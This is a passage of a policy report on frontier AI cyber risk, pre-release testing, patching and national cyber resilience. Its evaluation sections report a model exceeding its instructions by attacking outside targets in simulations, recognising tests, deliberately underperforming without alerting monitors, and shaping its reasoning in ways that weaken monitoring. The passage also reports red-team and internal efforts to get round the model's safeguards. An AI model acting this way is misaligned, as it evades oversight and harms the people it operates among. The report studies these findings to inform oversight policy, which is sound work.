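OpenAI then limited Astra's most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers, as Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported. The company planned to extend access to verified defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. Under the standard safeguards, Astra completed 2.4% of requests to create a working demonstration of a flaw, compared with 92% under Daybreak Blue. For authorised attack exercises, the rate rose from 7.4% to 76.9%. Daybreak Blue still has limits, and under it Astra fully completed only 3.5% of a separate set of arbitrary cyber requests.

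The public and restricted versions are the same model with different safeguards. A criminal who takes over a defender's account could get much more help from the model than an ordinary customer, so OpenAI requires extra account security from individual users of Daybreak Blue.

Several outside organisations examined Astra before its release:

| Organisation | What it tested | Main result |
|---|---|---|
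| Irregular | Finding and exploiting flaws in real software and hardware | Solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol |
| AISI | Whether Astra exceeds its instructions in a simulated cyber test | Attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs, but only 2 of 500 when the instructions explicitly ruled out internet access |
| SecureBio | Biological ability and refusals | Refused 82.9% of the requests it should refuse, compared with 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol |
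| Apollo Research | Deception and sabotage | Low rates of misbehaviour, which Apollo considered weak evidence |
| Four private red teams | Ways around the safeguards | Found none serious enough to meet OpenAI's criteria |

The private red teams could see which layer of safeguards had blocked each request, so their failure is more reassuring than ordinary users' failure would be. But OpenAI's internal testers found new ways to get help with exploits, which the company says it has addressed.

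None of these organisations had a vote. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders, made a recommendation based on an internal report that also contains details too sensitive to publish. The company's leadership then decided the safeguards were sufficient.

### Claude Opus 5.5 and the line between CB-1 and CB-2

Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 5.5 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2. The company's assessments of related models help explain what each finding involves.

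Anthropic had already concluded that Claude Mythos Preview probably crossed CB-1. One reason, according to *CB Threat Models*, was that the model gave specific, usable information that saved even experts substantial time. This evidence is indirect because CB-1 concerns people with basic training, and a model that saves experts time may not enable a novice to do the work at all. Treating the threshold as crossed is therefore partly a precaution, which is reasonable while laboratory trials with novices cover only older models.

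CB-2 is harder to assess, because the developer has to argue from the model's failures on less dangerous tasks. OpenAI has the same problem with its Critical level for biology. It gave Astra four substitute tasks based on laboratory data, such as predicting how changes to a harmless protein would affect its function, and Astra scored below the threshold on all four. OpenAI set three of the thresholds partly by surveying 14 outside experts, and it describes those three as preliminary. If the experts had suggested lower thresholds, the same scores might have counted as a warning.

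Developers can also justify a release by comparing the model with an earlier one. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, the predecessor of Opus 5.5, noted that the model was not more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which the company had already released to the public. Such a comparison saves time, but any mistake in the earlier assessment carries over to the new one. A model can also be weaker overall and still be better at one dangerous task, so the comparison needs to cover the abilities named in the threshold.

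A useful outside check on the CB-2 judgement would need specialists in the relevant science, a version of the model that doesn't refuse, and access to the threat model. OpenAI gave SecureBio a non-refusing version of Astra. A test of refusals, such as BioTIER, can't serve as this check.

Anthropic also restricts some of its models by offering them in two forms. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are two configurations of one model, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). Fable is for general use and has additional safeguards that block certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity.

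### Models that recognise a test

A model may detect that it is being tested and behave better than in ordinary use. Apollo Research found that references to being tested appeared in Astra's written reasoning in 41.1% of samples at a high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the maximum. The rate for the older GPT-5.5 at the high setting was 27.7%. Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way.

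The more often a model recognises that it is being tested, the more its test results can understate its misbehaviour. Suppose a model always behaves well when it recognises a test, and testers see misbehaviour in 0.01% of all test runs. If it recognises the test in half of the runs, it misbehaves in 0.02% of the rest, only twice the measured rate. If it recognises the test in 99% of them, it misbehaves in 1% of the rest, a hundred times the measured rate.

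OpenAI's best evidence that test awareness doesn't explain Astra's improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol comes from a simulation based on more than 54,000 real tasks from its own staff. Astra received about 53% fewer flags for serious misconduct than GPT-5.6 Sol, and about 57% fewer when OpenAI excluded every case in which either model's reasoning mentioned a test. This is good evidence as long as the models' reasoning mentions a test whenever they recognise one.

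This assumption is becoming less reliable. OpenAI asked models to follow arbitrary rules when writing their reasoning, such as alternating capital and lowercase letters. Among passages of similar length, Astra followed the rules 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. When told to, Astra could also deliberately do badly on a test without alerting monitors built to detect this. OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide complex reasoning inside ordinary text. Most of these results also come from experiments that encouraged the model to evade its monitors. The results still weaken the main method of checking whether a model has recognised a test.

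Recognising a test can also make a model look more dangerous. In AISI's simulated attacks, Astra often considered that its surroundings might be fake. If it attacked outside targets only when it correctly believed they were simulated, AISI's results would overstate how readily it would attack real ones. AISI was still investigating this when OpenAI published the card.

The problem matters less for Astra's Critical rating, because a model can't produce a working attack by doing badly on purpose. It matters more for claims that a model is well behaved or that it lacks an ability, such as the judgement that Opus 5.5 hasn't reached CB-2.

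### Other weaknesses in the evidence

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so highly that it no longer distinguishes between them. OpenAI retired two of its older cyber tests for this reason. Replacing a saturated test of dangerous ability with a harder test and a new threshold can create false reassurance, because a low score may reflect a badly designed test rather than a lack of ability. The saturated test doesn't carry this risk, because the model has already passed it.

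In one of OpenAI's biology tests, for example, the model had to find the working designs among five candidates without being told how many worked. Some versions of the model inferred from the name of a setting in the test software that only one did. OpenAI retired the test because of this and other flaws, even though Astra had scored zero on it and GPT-5.6 Sol 7.6%. Developers have to replace tests as models improve, and outsiders can judge the change if developers publish the old results and their reasons for dropping the tests, as OpenAI did. Tests that require models to find unknown flaws in current software are harder to saturate than fixed sets of questions.

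Outside testers often have very little time. Apollo had three days with Astra, and only two with fast access to a version whose reasoning it could read. Astra's attack on the browser took 41 hours in all, so a tester with three days could barely have completed one such attempt before writing it up. Developers reply that their own teams test for much longer and that regular partners can reuse methods from earlier launches. These points are fair for known dangers, but three days still leaves outside testers little time to discover new ones.

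The most basic objection is that developers assess their own models. OpenAI sets the thresholds, chooses most of the tests, decides whether the safeguards are sufficient and earns money from the release. It has also said that it may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model, so a competitor's lower standards could lead OpenAI to lower its own.

The developer does know the model best, and OpenAI delayed its own product by rating Astra Critical. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) lists Astra's reduced monitorability, meaning that monitors can learn less from its reasoning, among the most important facts about the launch. The company still released the model, mainly because its behavioural tests showed that Astra respected restrictions better than its predecessor. Such tests are less reliable when a model is aware of being tested. OpenAI may have judged this correctly, but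 an outsider with no stake in the launch would have been better placed to decide how much weight to give the tests.

### Testing by the US government

President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 (EO 14409) created a voluntary scheme for the most capable cyber models. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), national security agencies build classified tests and use them to identify "covered frontier models". Participating developers then give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before sharing them with "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure. MeriTalk notes that the order expressly rules out using the scheme to impose mandatory licensing or approval.

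*US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (Rozen, 2026) reported on 3 August that the administration had settled the details of the tests. The official did not say what the tests would measure or how the government would report the results. More than two months later, the Federation was still objecting to the secrecy. The order contains no public definition of a covered model, and there are no public criteria for becoming a trusted partner. There are good reasons to keep the test questions secret, since they could help attackers and future models could learn the answers, but neither reason applies to the rules for choosing partners.

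The Federation also criticises the role of the NSA, whose director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, act as independent assessors. These centres already do classified work for the government and don't depend on AI developers for money. Government agencies would still make the final decision. An additional assessor would take time and money, but it could catch a mistake that the NSA might otherwise repeat with every model.

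Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November to make testing compulsory. MeriTalk reports that developers would have to give the NSA access to covered models, training information, safety tests and deployment plans before the first release and after substantial changes. The NSA would have 30 days to look for dangerous cyber, chemical, biological and radiological abilities, and could take another 30. The developer would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before release, but could go ahead if the government missed its deadline. The bill has gone to two House committees.

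States have made smaller demands. California's law on advanced AI, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish their safety policies and to disclose the extent to which outside evaluators took part in assessing a new model, but it doesn't require them to commission an audit.

### Testing in Britain and the European Union

AISI has no legal right to examine a model before release, so it depends on agreements with developers. These agreements can give it considerable access, as with Astra, but a developer can decide when testing starts and which version AISI receives.

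More money will help AISI use the access it gets. Reid (2026), in *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab*, reported in October that the institute would receive an extra £120m. (The article gives the sum in euros, but its dollar conversion matches pounds.) AISI was already the best-funded government body that regularly evaluates advanced models. The funding could pay for more ranges like Zero Energy, but it doesn't give AISI the power to insist on testing a model or delay its release.

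The European Union has more legal power. Its AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The provider must evaluate the model (including through documented adversarial testing), reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from cyberattack. These duties began in August 2025, but providers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* includes large-scale cyberattacks among the systemic risks it covers.

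Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand information, evaluate a model itself, restrict it or withdraw it from the market, and fine the provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15m, whichever is higher. But providers don't need approval before release, so the Commission may not discover that a model is dangerous until customers have it. If the model is open-weight, withdrawing it then won't remove the copies people have already downloaded.

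### Mandatory or voluntary testing

The best argument for mandatory testing is that a voluntary scheme is weakest where testing matters most. A company under pressure from a rival has the strongest reason to shorten or skip the tests, and a careless company can stay out of the scheme. Gottheimer adds that outside testing companies lack the capacity and security clearances to replace the government. A government agency that knows which systems foreign spies are attacking can test for dangers a developer wouldn't think of.

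Supporters of voluntary testing argue, with good reason, that useful tests change within months, so a law could fix a procedure that soon measures the wrong thing. Developers who cooperate willingly may also share more than a law would require, including model versions without safeguards and records of the model's reasoning. If approval were mandatory, a government could also delay a company it disliked. This is a realistic concern in the United States, given CAISI's reported ties to the White House.

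These objections are stronger against a power to block releases than against a duty to provide access. A law could require developers to hand over a model for a fixed period, let the agency choose and update its tests, and have an independent assessor check the findings. This would cover companies that now refuse to take part and give officials less opportunity to punish a particular developer. A power to block releases would still be valuable for open-weight models.

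Any mandatory scheme also needs enough staff. Under the proposed American law, an overloaded NSA could miss its deadline, and the developer could then release the model without a completed review. Hiring more testers would fix that, but it wouldn't help with models from foreign developers who don't submit to American rules. Gottheimer's other bill would ban Chinese open-weight models from US government devices, but attackers could still download them.

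## Finding and fixing software flaws before attackers use them

Defenders can use the same models as attackers to search for flaws, but they benefit only if they can then get a fix onto the machines that need it.

Fixing a flaw usually starts when someone finds it and reports it privately to the software's maintainers, who write and test a fix. They publish the fix with a short description and a CVE number, the standard public identifier for a known flaw. Every organisation that runs the software then has to install the fix. Delays at any stage help attackers. Somebody else may find the same flaw while the maintainers are working on it. Publishing the fix also alerts attackers, who can compare the old and new versions to see what changed.

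### How long organisations stay exposed

Help Net Security's *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure* (2026) reports that the security company Rapid7 tracked 43 serious flaws that attackers began exploiting in the third quarter of 2026, and found an average of three days between publication and exploitation. Organisations take much longer to install patches: CyberScoop, a security news site, reports that Verizon studied more than 13,000 organisations in 2025 and found a median of 43 days to patch a flaw fully, up from 32 the year before.

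If attackers start on day three and an organisation installs the fix on day 43, it is exposed for 40 days. *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the credit rating company found a median of 87 days for exploited flaws, which would mean 84 days of exposure. Halving Verizon's figure of 43 days would still leave an organisation exposed for more than 18 days.

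These windows are rough because they combine an average from one group of flaws with a median from another. They also depend on how researchers measure the start of exploitation. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026), from the security company VulnCheck, puts the median time from publication to known exploitation at 80 days, down from 120 in 2025. Its count includes flaws that attackers took months or years to exploit. By contrast, Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* reports that in 2025 attackers exploited flaws, on average, seven days before a fix existed, compared with 63 days after in 2018.

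| Source of the exploitation figure | Exploitation starts | Exposure if the fix goes in on day 43 |
|---|---|---|
| Rapid7 | Day 3 | 40 days |
| VulnCheck | Day 80 | None |
| Mandiant | Day −7 | 50 days |

An organisation that takes 43 days to patch a flaw is safe from many slow attacks but badly exposed to fast ones. VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited 23% of the flaws it tracked on or before the day they were published, which no patching schedule can prevent.

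Attackers use only a small share of published flaws. Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026) reports that Google saw exploitation of only 0.23% of the flaws published in the first eight months of 2026. But the number published each month rose from 5,045 to 10,740 over that period, so organisations have far more to sort through to find the dangerous ones.

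### What defenders have found with AI

Mozilla's work on its Firefox browser is the clearest success. According to VPNCentral's *Claude Mythos helped Mozilla find 271 Firefox vulnerabilities ahead of Firefox 150* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 flaws in a two-week project early in the year. Mozilla then got early access to Mythos Preview, and in April it released a version of Firefox that fixed 271 flaws the newer model had found.

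The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos* reports that, according to Mozilla, "an elite human researcher" could have found every flaw it had seen. The improvement was in quantity and speed. Mozilla was unusually well placed to benefit because it has engineers who know the code and can send updates directly to users.

The British government has had similar results with its own software. *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams* (Witts, 2026) quotes Paul Chichester, the NCSC's director of operations, who said in June 2026 that government teams were using AI to find flaws that would otherwise have taken "weeks or months" to uncover. Figures released in December show 1,352 flaws in 548 code collections across 18 departments, or about 2.5 per collection, according to parliamentary documents cited in *1.300 de breșe de securitate, identificate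 cu ajutorul AI* (Moise, 2026). CNA's *UK says AI trial found more than 1,300 security flaws* reports that the government had fixed every critical flaw and found no evidence that attackers had used any of the flaws. The government is spending another £24m to extend the work.

### The PHP flaws

In October 2026, two critical flaws became public in PHP, a programming language used by about 70% of websites. Under some conditions, they let an attacker take control of a web server without a password. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws* (2026) reports that PHP's maintainers had known about the underlying problem since 2024 but had not found a way to exploit or fix it.

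On 30 July, researchers at the security company Calif began examining PHP with OpenAI's models, and by 11 August they had found a flaw that an attacker could use. OpenAI's researchers found it the same day. The security company Wiz independently found its first PHP flaw on 19 August, according to OKdiario's *Escondidos más de una década* (2026). The fix required major changes to PHP and came out on 21 October, 71 days after Calif's discovery.

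The maintainers had planned to release it a day later, but another security company accidentally published its own patch early. The Vanguard USA's *PHP2Shell* reports that Cloudflare, which protects many websites from attack, switched on defences about nine hours before the announcement. Cloudflare saw thousands of attempted attacks in the ten hours before the announcement and millions afterwards.

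The NCSC told organisations that couldn't install the fix to take their systems offline. Britain took down 32 government services, mostly as a precaution, and Australia's cyber agency took down the website that carried its advice. Three weeks later, ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders* found only a handful of confirmed break-ins, mainly through firewalls whose management pages were open to the internet.

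The small number of break-ins partly reflects the precautions. Live websites may also be harder to attack than demonstration systems, which led some specialists to conclude that the threat was overblown. Some intrusions may still come to light.

It's also hard to say how much of the discovery to credit to AI. A person at Calif chose where to look and built on a similar flaw from 2004. Wiz claimed that one researcher had done in a week what would have taken a large team months, but Wiz was describing its own product. More worryingly, several teams found these flaws within weeks of one another. Calif's researcher said he used only models and tools that anyone could get, so an attacker might also have found the flaws during the 71 days.

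### Giving defenders a head start

Under staged access, a developer lets selected defenders use a capable model before the public can. OpenAI calls this early-access period the "Defender's Window". Defenders use the period to find and repair software flaws before attackers have a comparable tool.

Anthropic's Project Glasswing programme began in April 2026 with the model Mythos Preview. Ars Technica's *Mozilla* (2026) quotes the company as restricting the model to "a limited group of critical industry partners". Anthropic later claimed 23,019 findings. Garrity could trace only 126 of these to published CVEs, one of which attackers had exploited. He also found that Anthropic's public record of disclosures had never grown beyond its original 1,611 entries, although more than 150 findings had passed the company's own disclosure deadline.

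This is good reason to doubt that all 23,019 findings were useful. But 126 probably understates how many flaws defenders fixed. Mozilla alone fixed 271 with Mythos Preview, so either Anthropic's record leaves out some partners' work or many fixes never get their own CVE. Google notes that cloud companies often fix flaws in their services without requesting a CVE.

OpenAI runs Daybreak, an access programme for vetted defenders, and Patch the Planet, which offers its models to people looking for flaws in open-source software. Calif worked on PHP through Patch the Planet. MeriTalk's *CISA Urges Immediate Patching of Critical PHP Flaws* reports that OpenAI has committed $1bn in subsidised Daybreak access, mainly for organisations that protect essential services with few security staff.

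Those organisations were the most obviously missing from the early stages. A developer that can admit only a few partners has good reason to choose those whose software reaches the most people. A small utility benefits if it uses those partners' products, but nobody is examining its own unusual systems. Subsidised access helps only if the utility has someone who can use the model and act on the results.

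The head start ends when comparable models become available to everyone. If open-weight models lag by four to seven months, as AISI estimated in July 2026, an open-weight equivalent of Mythos Preview would have appeared between August and November 2026, and an equivalent of GPT-6 Astra would appear between January and April 2027. These dates assume that the lag stays the same and that equal scores on AISI's tasks mean equal usefulness to an attacker.

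The shortest estimate of the lag, four months, leaves little time to find flaws and install fixes. Calif took 12 days to find the first PHP flaw, the fix took another 71, and a typical organisation would need about 43 more to install it. The total is about 126 days, slightly more than four months, for one urgent flaw with help from several large companies.

### The work that AI has not removed

Finding flaws used to be the slow part for many projects, but now maintainers often have more reports than they can check. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* explains that a model can write a false report in moments, while a maintainer may need hours to establish that it is wrong. If a project receives 60 reports a week and each takes two hours to check, it needs three people working full time just to check them.

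Few open-source projects have that many. Tom's Hardware's *Lack of staff and funding* reports that the foundation that supports PHP has one full-time employee and 14 contractors, most of them part-time. Work on the problem behind the October flaws had "stalled and restarted repeatedly over months". Root.cz's *PHP Foundation je podfinancovaná, má jen jednoho zaměstnance na plný úvazek* adds that PHP now receives almost twice as many proposed code changes as a year ago, but the number of developers hasn't grown to match. Better models may produce fewer false reports, as Mozilla found, but when a report is good, someone still has to write a fix that doesn't break anything else.

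Many users couldn't install the PHP fix when it arrived. Nearly 73% of installations ran versions the project no longer supported, though some could get unofficial fixes. Customers of shared hosting companies had to wait for their provider. Even organisations that had updated struggled to confirm they were safe, because the version number a server reported was often misleading.

Equipment in factories and utilities can be even harder to update, because stopping it may interrupt a service. "We all have systems we can't patch," Chichester said in June. He advised designing networks with those systems in mind and rehearsing what to do after an intrusion.

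Public bodies seem to have particular trouble fixing flaws. Help Net Security's *Most open critical and high flaws are over 90 days old* (2026) reports that, among customers of the security company Detectify, public bodies resolved only 8.3% of serious flaws within 90 days, while consumer goods companies resolved 46.2%. Detectify's chief executive blames old systems, slow purchasing and divided responsibility, which can leave a security team knowing what to change on a machine it doesn't own. An AI tool that finds more flaws in such an organisation mostly adds to its backlog of unfixed ones.

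### Government measures

Britain is creating a £70m National Exposure and Real-Time Vulnerability Centre (NERV). Eastern Eye reports that it will use AI tools to find flaws across critical infrastructure and the wider economy. A further £60m will go to a National Cyber Shield that uses AI agents for defence. Security minister Dan Jarvis said in April that the aim was to find and repair flaws at machine speed, according to Computer Weekly's *UK to build ‘national cyber shield’ to protect against AI cyber threats*.

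NERV will be most useful if it also helps owners make repairs. A service that monitors central government's systems offers an encouraging precedent. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* reports that AI minister Kanishka Narayan said the service had helped cut the time to fix identified weaknesses from 50 days to eight. With Rapid7's three-day figure, an eight-day fix would leave a window of five days instead of 47. Repeating this across thousands of private companies will be harder, because the government can't simply instruct them to act.

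In the United States, the executive order of 2 June 2026 created a clearinghouse led by the Treasury. It coordinates the detection, verification and repair of software flaws, according to *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, a strategy paper from the Washington think tank CSIS. AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure take part voluntarily, while CISA and the testing centre at NIST provide expertise. The order also gives the government early access to new models, which could allow agencies time to prepare.

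CISA has separately tightened its expectations for patching. Garrity reports that CISA's directive BOD 26-04 calls for fixes in as little as three days when a flaw is especially dangerous, for example because attackers are already using it. Another directive concerns network devices that their makers no longer support.

CSIS wants Congress to go further by requiring or rewarding searches for flaws and paying for repairs where money is short, including in open-source projects, small firms and local utilities. It also wants the government to set security standards for the software it buys, which would push suppliers to improve products that private customers use too. Such standards are a sensible way to help organisations that will never have a security team, although they do nothing for the old equipment those organisations already own.

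### Whether AI favours attack or defence

Bobby Holley, Firefox's chief technology officer, argues that defenders "finally have a chance to win, decisively", because a program contains a finite number of flaws and defenders with good enough tools can find them all (TechRepublic, *Mozilla Fixes 271 Firefox Bugs Using Anthropic’s Mythos AI*, 2026).

Whether developers can remove all of a program's flaws depends on how quickly they add new ones. Suppose a program has 1,000 flaws and its developers remove 300 a year. If new code adds 100 a year, none will be left after five years. If it adds 400, the total will rise by 100 a year. CSIS notes warnings that AI-generated code introduces flaws in more than 10% of cases, so AI could increase the number of flaws added each year as well as the number removed.

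Those who expect attackers to benefit from AI point to the weeks after a flaw is published. Google counted 141 exploited flaws in the first eight months of 2026, more than the 127 in all of 2025. It thinks attackers may be using AI to study published fixes and work out how to attack people who haven't installed them. In one case, a defensive AI agent discovered a flaw, and attackers used it within four days of its publication.

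Garrity's figures are less alarming. Newly exploited flaws rose 10% from the previous six months, while published flaws rose 45%. Attackers had exploited 14 of 1,061 flaws found with AI, or 1.3%, about the same as the overall rate. He concludes that the effect so far is "real but modest" and that giving defenders better models is more likely to help them than to help attackers. Rapid7's Christiaan Beek likewise says that an explosion in exploitation "hasn't materialized". AI played an operational part in only 8% of the threat reports his company tracked.

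The two counts use different criteria. VulnCheck recorded 495 newly exploited flaws in six months, a third of them in website management software, while Google recorded far fewer over a longer period. The high-risk cases in Google's count rose from 28 in 2025 to 75 in eight months, so serious exploitation may be growing even if the broad total isn't growing much. Both counts end before Astra's release.

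Defenders are likely to gain where they get strong models early, have engineers to fix flaws and can update users' machines automatically. Firefox meets all three conditions. Attackers are likely to gain where a fix becomes public but most users can't install it for months, as is the case for much PHP software and many utilities.

techUK's *AI didn’t create the weaknesses, it’s revealed them* (2026) reports that the NCSC expects well-resourced organisations to gain most from defensive AI, while those with old technology fall behind and become more attractive targets. The agency's long-term answer is software built so that whole classes of flaw can't occur, because finding and patching each one by hand will be too slow. That would help with new systems, but organisations will keep running the existing ones for years.

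## Keeping essential services running under attack

Patching software quickly reduces the number of successful attacks, but some intruders will still get in. Governments therefore have to decide which services the country cannot do without and make sure that the people who run them can spot an intruder, isolate the affected machines, keep the service running by other means and rebuild.

Estonia was the first state to suffer a coordinated, large-scale cyberattack, which hit its government, banks and media in 2007, according to *Insights from the exploratory research activity*, a study by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. In *National Cyber Resilience in the Age of AI*, Raieste, Grünberg and colleagues (2026) draw on that experience to propose six policies for a state under sustained attack. The Estonian Ministry of Justice and Digital Affairs published the paper in June 2026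 as a contribution to debate, so it is not a statement of Estonian law. Its ten authors include officials, bankers and a professor. Two, including the first author, work for the technology company Nortal, which may benefit if governments buy more digital infrastructure.

### Choosing what must not fail

The first policy is to name in law a "Minimum Viable State", meaning the functions a country cannot lose even for an hour. Raieste and colleagues divide everything else into two lower tiers:

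| Tier | Examples | Tolerable interruption | What the state would require |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum Viable State | Population registers, control of electricity and water, emergency lines, settlement of payments between banks | Minutes | Continuous independent audit and a rehearsed fallback |
| Regulated essential services | Ports, customs, benefits, most of the health service | Hours to days | Audits, limits on exposure to the internet, published recovery targets |
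| Wider economy | Small firms, local government back offices | Longer, within limits | Basic standards, enforced through purchasing, insurance and consumer law |

A function belongs in the top tier only if losing it would quickly threaten something like life, public order or the payment system, and if any reduction in service would be unacceptable. The authors want to cap the list because spreading protection equally across all functions would leave each one poorly protected.

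For each function in the top tier, officials would keep a register of the services and products it depends on, who supplies them, and what would replace each supplier. A water company's entry might show that its pumps rely on one telephone network and on software from a foreign firm. The state would then have to choose whether to provide each service or product itself, regulate a domestic supplier, share a supplier with allies, or buy commercially with a right to inspect.

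ERR News' *Strategy document* reports that Estonia's 2026 security policy requires the country to be able to manage for 30 days if its outside links are cut. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Fragile Foundations Sprint* notes that the US agency CISA has identified 55 "National Critical Functions". These broad functions are harder to rank than to name, and ranking them would require agreement with states, cities and private owners. The United States has roughly 150,000 public water systems alone.

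### Identity, standards, people and public trust

Another policy protects the services that let people and computers check who they are dealing with, such as digital identity, electronic signatures and official registers. Estonia needs more than one of each, as it saw in 2017 when a flaw in the chip on its identity cards forced the government to suspend the certificates on about 750,000 of them. People had other ways to prove who they were, and the country kept working.

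Raieste and colleagues admit that the more a country relies on these services, the more an attacker gains by breaking them. They propose keeping the services separate, so that one failure cannot take down more than one layer, and holding copies of the most important registers abroad. Estonia already keeps some in Luxembourg. Britain and the United States would find this hard to copy because neither has a single digital identity that nearly everyone uses, and they would have to build one before they could harden it.

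The paper proposes a short list of minimum security controls that no regulated organisation may skip. Operators in the top tier could no longer certify themselves. A regulator could suspend an unsafe service or make it switch to its fallback, as an aviation authority can ground aircraft. This power would be time-limited and open to challenge in court. Estonia has a national information security standard to build on, and the Estonian government's *Cybersecurity Strategy 2024–2030* (2024) covers its implementation.

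The power to suspend a service is useful only if customers can switch to another supplier. If one company runs the records of half a country's hospitals, suspending its service could do more harm than the security flaw, and the company knows that. A large country with a few dominant suppliers would need to pay for alternatives before anyone took the threat of suspension seriously.

The paper also treats security staff, reservists, teachers and the public as one workforce. Estonia has conscription and a volunteer cyber unit within its Defence League, so it can call on specialists it could never employ permanently. Britain and the United States have more specialists, but most work for private companies, and neither country has conscription. Both countries could much more easily adopt the authors' recommendation to publish yearly figures on which kinds of government security staff are leaving.

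The last policy concerns what the government tells the public. Raieste and colleagues argue that attackers often cause disruption to make a government look incompetent. They recommend disclosing serious incidents within 24 hours, through a channel the public already knows. Since 2017, Estonians have been able to see which officials looked at their personal data. Raieste and colleagues also point to Taiwan, where ministries answer false rumours within about an hour.

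Investigators may know very little 24 hours after an attack, so a confident early statement may turn out to be wrong. A government can reduce that risk by announcing what has stopped working and what people should do, and waiting to say who was responsible.

### Defending at machine speed

Intruders now often act before an organisation can meet to decide on a response. Some of the ARTEX attackers gained privileged access in less than three hours. In its investigations of attacks in 2025, the security company Mandiant found that criminals who broke in and passed their access to another group typically did so within 22 seconds. Neither figure measures how long it takes to cause serious damage, but both leave little time to find the one manager authorised to disconnect a system.

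The remaining Estonian policy, defence at machine speed, therefore starts with legal authority. Parliament would define in advance when defenders may act, and courts could review their actions afterwards. Raieste and colleagues limit this power to systems inside the country. They also want an automatically updated map of the nation's digital systems and a cap, lowered over time, on each regulated organisation's internet-facing entry points and permanent administrator privileges. AI would sort alerts and contain minor incidents without waiting for a person.

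Britain's version is the £60m National Cyber Shield. NCSC's *Cyber Shield* (2026) describes a programme in which AI agents detect, analyse and respond to threats. According to ITPro's *The NCSC wants to build an AI-powered 'Cyber Shield'*, the agents would at first look for weaknesses and threats, and later fix weaknesses and contain break-ins. The NCSC also wants to scan critical British networks for exposed flaws and automatically block known malicious websites. Each organisation would keep control of the agents on its own systems.

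Some of these actions are much safer to automate than others. Blocking a known malicious address or asking a user to log in again causes little trouble if the alarm is false, and staff can undo it in seconds. Disconnecting a hospital's medication system or a power station's controls could endanger people even if there is no attack.

Defenders can use a simple calculation to decide when to isolate a machine. Let C be the harm from isolating it wrongly, L the harm from leaving a real intruder alone, and p the probability that the intruder is real. Isolation is worthwhile when p × L is greater than (1 − p) × C, or equivalently when p is greater than C ÷ (C + L). The figures below are invented.

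| Machine | Cost of a wrong isolation | Loss from a real intruder | Isolate if the chance of an intruder exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office laptop | £200 | £20,000 | 1% |
| Pump controller with no manual fallback | £300,000 | £700,000 | 30% |
| Pump controller when staff can run the pumps by hand | £30,000 | £700,000 | 4% |

The last row assumes that the intruder could still do the same damage to the equipment. A good manual fallback makes a false alarm less harmful, so the water company can let its software act on much weaker evidence. Without a fallback, a person should probably check first, even though the delay helps a real attacker. The formula also measures every harm in money, which is a poor way to set rules for equipment that keeps patients alive.

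Automated defence can go wrong on a very large scale because many organisations use the same product. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, stopping flights and disrupting hospitals. An intruder could also fake signs of an attack to make a company's own security software shut down a service. Defensive AI agents may also exceed their instructions, as GPT-6 Astra did in some of AISI's simulations, so they need technical limits on what they can access as well as written rules.

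Rik Ferguson of the security company Forescout, quoted in Professional Security's *Cyber Shield comments*, supports the British plan but warns that a wrong defensive action can disrupt a service as badly as an attack. He wants clear accountability for automated decisions. Under the plan, the system's owner authorises changes, but that does not settle who is liable when an authorised agent shuts down a healthy service. A sensible division would make the owner answerable for the limits it set, the supplier for defects in the product, and the government for any action it ordered. Contracts and laws would have to set this out before an incident, and every automated action would have to leave a record that a court could follow.

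### Fallbacks, exercises and recovery

The Institute for Security and Technology argues that the best ways to keep services going are often non-cyber measures. Staff might open a valve by hand, use a separate radio network or keep patient lists on paper. These methods work only while someone remembers how to use them. Raieste and colleagues call an untested fallback "a hope" and want staff to use the alternatives routinely so that they find faults before an attack.

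A good exercise tests decisions as well as equipment. Suppose a water company rehearses an attack that starts at 2am on a Sunday, when its head of security is abroad and email is down. The organisers record how long staff take to notice the intruder, find someone with authority to isolate the controls, and start running the pumps by hand. They include a false alarm to see whether anyone disconnects a healthy system. The company then restores its records onto clean machines to check that the backup works. Afterwards, the company gives each problem an owner and a deadline.

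An AI-enabled attacker could work all night, try another route within minutes of being blocked, and attack the water company's electricity supplier and repair contractor at the same time. Organisers of the exercise would therefore need to involve several organisations and give them fewer specialists than they need.

Countries already run large exercises with live defenders. In Locked Shields, which NATO's cyber defence centre in Estonia holds every year, national teams defend simulated networks against a red team. AISI's Zero Energy range is probably the closest public test of an AI-run attack on a protected network, but it had no live defenders. Adding an AI attacker to an exercise like Locked Shields would show how much human defenders slow it down. Because of the break-ins during tests in 2026, the organisers would have to keep the attacking model on an isolated copy of the network.

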